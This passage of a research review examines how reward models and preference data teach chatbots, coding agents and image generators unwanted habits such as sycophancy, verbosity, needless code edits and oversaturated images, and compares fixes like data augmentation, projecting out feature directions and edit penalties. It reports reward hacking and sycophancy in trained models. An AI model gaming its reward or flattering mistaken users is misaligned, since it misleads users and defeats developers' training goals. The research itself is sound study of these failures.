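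The same method failed on OLMo 3's sycophancy, even after Blank and colleagues had removed 60,000 pairs. They found that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the part of Dolci written by the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect. The signal was spread so widely that the model could still learn sycophancy from the remaining pairs. Reversing the labels had already shown that the data caused the sycophancy, so the failed removal didn't rule out the dataset as the cause.

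Rosser and Lee had similar trouble tracing habits to fine-tuning examples. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible for a habit usually worked no better than removing examples at random. Deleting the bold markers from every example didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text. Their best methods did work when they had planted the cause themselves, so faulty methods alone don't explain these results. They suspect that fine-tuning on almost any chat data brings out a chatbot persona, including its habits, that the base model already has. They used a small adapter and about 1% of the usual data, so full training might give different results.

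An apparent success can also mislead. One of Rosser and Lee's filters seemed to stop the model from bringing up ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as a chatbot. Removing data at random and testing unrelated habits help catch this kind of error.

### From first sighting to causal claim

Suppose a developer notices that its chatbot has started ending practical answers with a proverb. All the figures in this plan are invented.

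1. **Define and count.** The developer writes a rule for what counts as an unrequested proverb and runs 5,000 fixed prompts that don't ask for one. Proverbs appear in 6% of answers.
2. **Test the causes that need no training.** It reruns the prompts without the system prompt or any rewriting, at several levels of randomness and with a single draft per answer. The rate stays near 6%, so the habit is in the weights.
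3. **Compare checkpoints.** Among usable answers, the base model has a rate of 0.5%. The rate is 1% after supervised fine-tuning and 6% after reinforcement learning. Most of the growth came in the last stage.
4. **Audit the reward model.** The developer adds and removes proverbs with the two-rewrite method described earlier. A proverb raises the score by 0.2 on average. At β = 0.1, the formula for the optimum predicts that the odds will rise about 7.4 times, which would take the rate from 1% to about 7%. The bonus is large enough to explain the habit.
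5. **Train twins.** From the same fine-tuned checkpoint, the developer trains three models with the original reward. It trains three more with a reward model that reads each answer only after a program has deleted any closing proverb. The rates are about 6% in the first group and 1% in the second.
6. **Look for the pairs.** Using a validation set in which the answer without a proverb wins, the developer finds the 5% of preference pairs with the most harmful influence. It removes them, retrains the reward model and the chatbot, and compares the result with removing a random 5%. If only the targeted removal lowers the rate, those pairs contributed to the habit. If neither does, the cause may be spread across the data.

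An outside researcher without access to the weights or training data can complete only step 1 and parts of step 2, which is enough to report the habit but not to attribute it to the reward. After step 5, the developer can say that scoring the proverbs raised their rate from 1% to about 6% in this model. The developer would need to repeat the twin experiment with another base model before claiming that the reward has this effect in general.

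## What reduces the additions, and at what cost?

To reduce additions, developers can change the preference data, the reward model, the optimization process or the finished output. Many studies repair a reward model and test only that model. They show that it chooses better between prepared answers, but they don't use it to train a chatbot or an image generator, so they can't show that users would see fewer additions.

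### Adding pairs in which the habit loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues followed their audit of text reward models with a fix called counterfactual data augmentation. They searched the models' training data for pairs of answers that both lacked a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then rewrote the losing answer to add the feature, and the researchers paired it with the original winner. Training on these pairs teaches a reward model not to prefer a worse answer because it contains jargon. They mixed in ordinary votes from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from being too artificial.

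Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models already chose structured answers as often as people did, and sycophantic ones slightly less often, so the extra pairs moved them away from human preferences. Developers using this method therefore have to name the feature in advance and check that people dislike it.

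He and colleagues remove part of that burden by using their explainer to propose the features. They too add each feature to losing answers and retrain the reward model, but they also train a control on the same amount of ordinary preference data. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, RM-Mistral-7B rose from 70.2 to 78.7, but the control reached 76.2, so most of that gain came with extra data of any kind. Targeting helped more on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark of 12 biases, where the score rose from 69.0 to 74.5 and the control reached only 70.1. Targeted training also slightly lowered the score on a general test, from 63.5 to 62.2. A newer Skywork model gained little from the targeted pairs on any test.

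Developers can also change the question they ask annotators. Mannering and colleagues found that asking about fidelity reduced the attractiveness bias in their user study. They also suggest having annotators rate several qualities separately, as ImageReward's annotators did. Neither change costs much, but Mannering and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the two sets of rankings, so the benefit to a generator is unknown.

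### Removing a feature from a text score

A reward model converts a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and computes the score from it. Fein and colleagues looked for the direction in these states that corresponds to verbosity. They averaged the states for verbose correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a vector p of length one. They then correct each state h as follows:

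corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The correction removes the part of the state h that lies along the direction p. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected state is (0, 4). The reward model then scores the corrected state without retraining.

On the mathematics problems described earlier, the correction reduced both DeBERTa's preference for verbose answers and the newer models' penalty on them. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. On general requests, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, the share of chosen answers that were correct rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Selecting answers is a stronger test than scoring prepared pairs, but they didn't train a language model with the corrected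 scores.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In one experiment, Fein and colleagues labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence, then measured the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and whether the model had picked the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised that correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. A weaker correction left the second model's correlation intact, so developers need to tune the strength for each reward model.

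The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. They suggest that unwanted features overlap with real signs of quality and with one another, so correcting one may redirect the bias instead of removing it.

The formula for the optimum shows when such a redirection might happen during training. At a fixed β, removing the bonus for lists leaves the multiplier for bold text unchanged, so bold text stays as common as it would be with the bonus. But if a developer trains until the model has moved a fixed distance from the reference model, a run that no longer adds lists can add more bold text before it stops.

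Liu and colleagues correct several features at once. Their method, BiasReducer, edits only the last layer of the reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, w · h + b. For each feature, it estimates a direction C along which the states vary with that feature, and reduces the part of the weights that lies along C:

new w = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

The strength λ is the largest value that lowers accuracy on held-out pairs by no more than a set amount. BiasReducer ranks the features by their influence on the scores of a new collection of answers, then applies the most relevant edits. It can do this without data on which answers people preferred, but it requires a list of candidate features, such as length, formatting, confidence and emoji, so it would miss an unlisted feature such as mentions of goblins.

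Across five reward models, average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. On the arena votes where people had chosen the shorter, plainer answer, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. Liu and colleagues then took the further step of training two small language models with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results:

| Language model and reward | Average words | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
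|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

Qwen's answers grew by 57 words with the original reward but by only 11 with the edited one, which also led to a higher quality rating. Because the reward was the only intended difference between the runs, this is good evidence that the original reward caused most of the growth. The benefit may be smaller with other reward models, since editing had improved RM-Mistral-7B more than any other on two of the three benchmarks. The judge rated only two habits, so another could have grown unnoticed.

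### Correcting image scores

Hong and colleagues added a reward instead of editing an existing one. Their ArtifactReward score is the probability that a model that accepts images answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. They improved the wording of the question automatically, using only about 200 example pictures. With the improved question, ArtifactReward gave the clean picture the higher score in 80% of their test pairs, compared with 53% for HPS.

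Adding ArtifactReward to HPS when training image generators raised the smaller Janus-Pro model's realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. In the larger model, realism rose from 0.47 to 0.66 and the aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58. Both aesthetic ratings were still above those of the untrained models, so adding ArtifactReward reversed only part of the aesthetic gain from HPS training. Colours also became less saturated, which may account for some of the drop in aesthetic ratings.

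A reward for realism could create a new default by making every picture look like a photograph. The improved question includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements, which is meant to prevent this. It names artifacts as the target but leaves the scorer to recognize particular faults, such as extra limbs, so developers don't have to list them all.

Mannering and colleagues tried to make existing scores independent of how attractive a face is. They start with the original score S and an estimate of attractiveness A from a separate predictor, and compute an adjusted score Ŝ:

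Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimize this loss:

L = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

(These β's are unrelated to the KL penalty.) The first term keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals. In the second, I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The weight λ, which they set to eight times the variance of the original scores, balances the two terms. If scores rose by 2 points from the least to the most attractive face (an invented figure), a β₀ of −2 would cancel that rise by taking 1.2 points more from a face rated 0.9 than from one rated 0.3.

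The adjustment was fitted on 1,000 pictures and tested on 9,000 others for each combination of scorer and generator. When HPSv3 scored pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the adjustment reduced the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four scorers and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the adjustment and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

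Mannering and colleagues didn't train a generator on the adjusted scores, and such a generator might learn to make attractive faces that the predictor underrates. The correlations also don't show whether a separate preference for youth remained. Mannering and colleagues want attractiveness to affect the score only when the prompt asks for it, but their formula has no term for the prompt, so it would also penalize an attractive face that the user had requested.

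### Limiting or rebalancing the optimization

A stronger KL penalty reduces additions without anyone having to specify the unwanted features. In the invented example from earlier, raising β from 0.2 to 1 would cut the share of answers with lists from 85% to 32%. But it would also hold back improvements. If a correct answer scores one point more than a wrong one, optimization multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 148 at β = 0.2 but by only 2.7 at β = 1.

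In the experiments described earlier, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. DPO-style models under a tighter limit relied more on simple features such as length. A stronger penalty makes a model change less, but it doesn't make the remaining changes more useful.

Combining rewards can also dilute a bias. If HPS and a reward that is neutral about colour each have half the weight, the bonus for saturated colour is halved, which has the same effect on saturation as doubling β. To reverse the bias, the other reward has to penalize saturation. This fits what Hong and colleagues saw when they combined HPS with the object detector. With HPS alone, their automatic scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps, while the combination gave steadier, more moderate gains. The saturation remained, probably because an object detector penalizes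 bright colours little, if at all.

Length penalties subtract points for longer answers. Fein and colleagues point out that developers often fit these penalties to the relationship between length and reward across many prompts, which may differ from the relationship among answers to one prompt. Their own correction did better than a method fitted this way in the best-of-64 test. A fixed penalty also penalizes useful detail along with padding. Overcorrection can create the opposite bias, as probably happened in the newer reward models that gave lower scores to verbose but correct mathematics answers.

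### Rewarding small edits

Code offers the most direct tests of trained models because researchers can count the changed lines. Zhu and colleagues' edit penalty, described earlier, reduced over-editing without making repairs less successful. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) uses a similar penalty in its EA-GRPO method, but applies it only to correct repairs, and only when enough of the model's attempts at the same bug have succeeded. This keeps the model from learning to make tiny edits before it can fix the bug. The penalty also doesn't require a known correct repair for comparison.

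Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, object that the size of an edit reveals little about whether it works. In two untrained models, the correlation between making a smaller edit and passing the tests was only 0.13 and 0.14. Their reward therefore measures which edited lines were needed:

precision = needed lines / all edited lines

recall = bugs fixed / all bugs

reward = 2/3 × tests passed + 1/3 × F₁

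F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and "tests passed" is 1 or 0. To check each repair, the method inserts the model's version into an otherwise correct program and runs the tests. If we ignore a small allowance for extra lines, a successful repair that changes ten lines when one would do has a precision of 0.1 and a reward of about 0.73, compared with 1.0 for the one-line repair.

The table compares several ways of training Qwen3.5-4B. Its last column shows how often the model made no changes when asked to fix a program that was already correct.

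| Training | Bugs repaired | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 15.3 | 30.6% |
| Reward for passing tests | 55.1% | 13.8 | 19.3% |
| EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 3.7 | 43.3% |
| PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 | 48.0% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that penalizing size directly sacrifices successful repairs. EA-GRPO did lower the repair rate by 1.8 percentage points in their 4-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 points in their 9-billion-parameter model. In their 27-billion-parameter model, however, EA-GRPO repaired 77.3% of the bugs, compared with 76.3% for the tests-only reward. It also broke 16.6% of the correct programs in that model, compared with 12.6% for tests only and 11.1% for PreciseCoder.

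Zhan and colleagues call ordinary reward training the root cause of over-editing, and the tests-only results partly support them. On new bugs, average edit size fell slightly in the two smaller models and rose only from 7.4 to 7.9 lines in the largest. But after training, a larger share of the edited lines was unnecessary in all three models, and the models changed correct programs more often. This is direct evidence that rewarding only passed tests can encourage some needless edits, even when it doesn't make the average edit longer.

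PreciseCoder trained only on single-line bugs, but it also reduced edit size by 63–71% on bugs that spanned several lines or needed changes in a whole project. Its main practical drawback is that training requires bugs with known repairs. When Zhan and colleagues gave the 9-billion-parameter model's reasoning to five stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the precision of those models' edits rose by 4.6 to 12.4 points without further training.

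Training a model to imitate small repairs may be less dependable than reinforcement learning with the edit penalty. Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on such repairs fitted the kinds of bugs in its examples too closely. Reinforcement learning with the penalty worked on new kinds of bugs and didn't make the model's general coding ability worse.

### Asking for less

The simplest way to reduce over-editing in code is to add an instruction. Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to their request and retested all 50 combinations of model and setting. Excess fell in every combination, with the average dropping from 0.195 to 0.131. The models' repairs also added 26.6% less complexity, and the success rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, one of the heaviest over-editors, nearly halved its excess, while Claude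 Opus 4.7 had little excess to remove.

These functions were short, and the instruction may help less in larger projects. Goel and colleagues cite Luo and colleagues' finding that asking agents for minimal patches barely helps there. An instruction also works only if the user or developer thinks to include it, and a trained model may not follow it. In Guo and colleagues' image tests, DanceFlux often returned polished pictures even when the prompt asked for flaws.

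Prompts that forbid a particular habit are narrower still. OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex had to name the creatures, and the habit could return wherever the ban was missing. Such prompts are useful as a quick fix for a released model.

### Cleaning up a finished patch

Goel and colleagues tested three ways to remove unneeded code without using the benchmark's hidden tests. One of them, stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed, raised average necessity only from 0.700 to 0.710, because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

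Another approach was a self-audit, in which models had to justify each unit of their patches and drop any they couldn't justify. They dropped 35.5% of the unneeded units, and 65.7% of all the units they dropped were unneeded. The audit broke only 1.8% of the patches.

The third approach was to prune the patch automatically. A program undid each unit in turn and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. It removed 67.3% of the unneeded units, but only 46.3% of what it removed was unneeded, and 89.1% of the patches still worked afterward. Most mistakes involved code whose behaviour neither set of tests covered. The method could be used on only 2,495 of 6,724 patches because the others lacked a suitable test command or failed an initial check.

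Based on the published percentages, pruning removed about 400 unneeded units and broke about 270 working patches. The self-audit, which covered more patches, removed about 800 and broke at most about 115. The self-audit is safer for a developer who plans to merge patches with little review. Pruning makes more sense for marking code for a person to inspect, because a wrong suggestion then wastes some reading time instead of breaking a working program.
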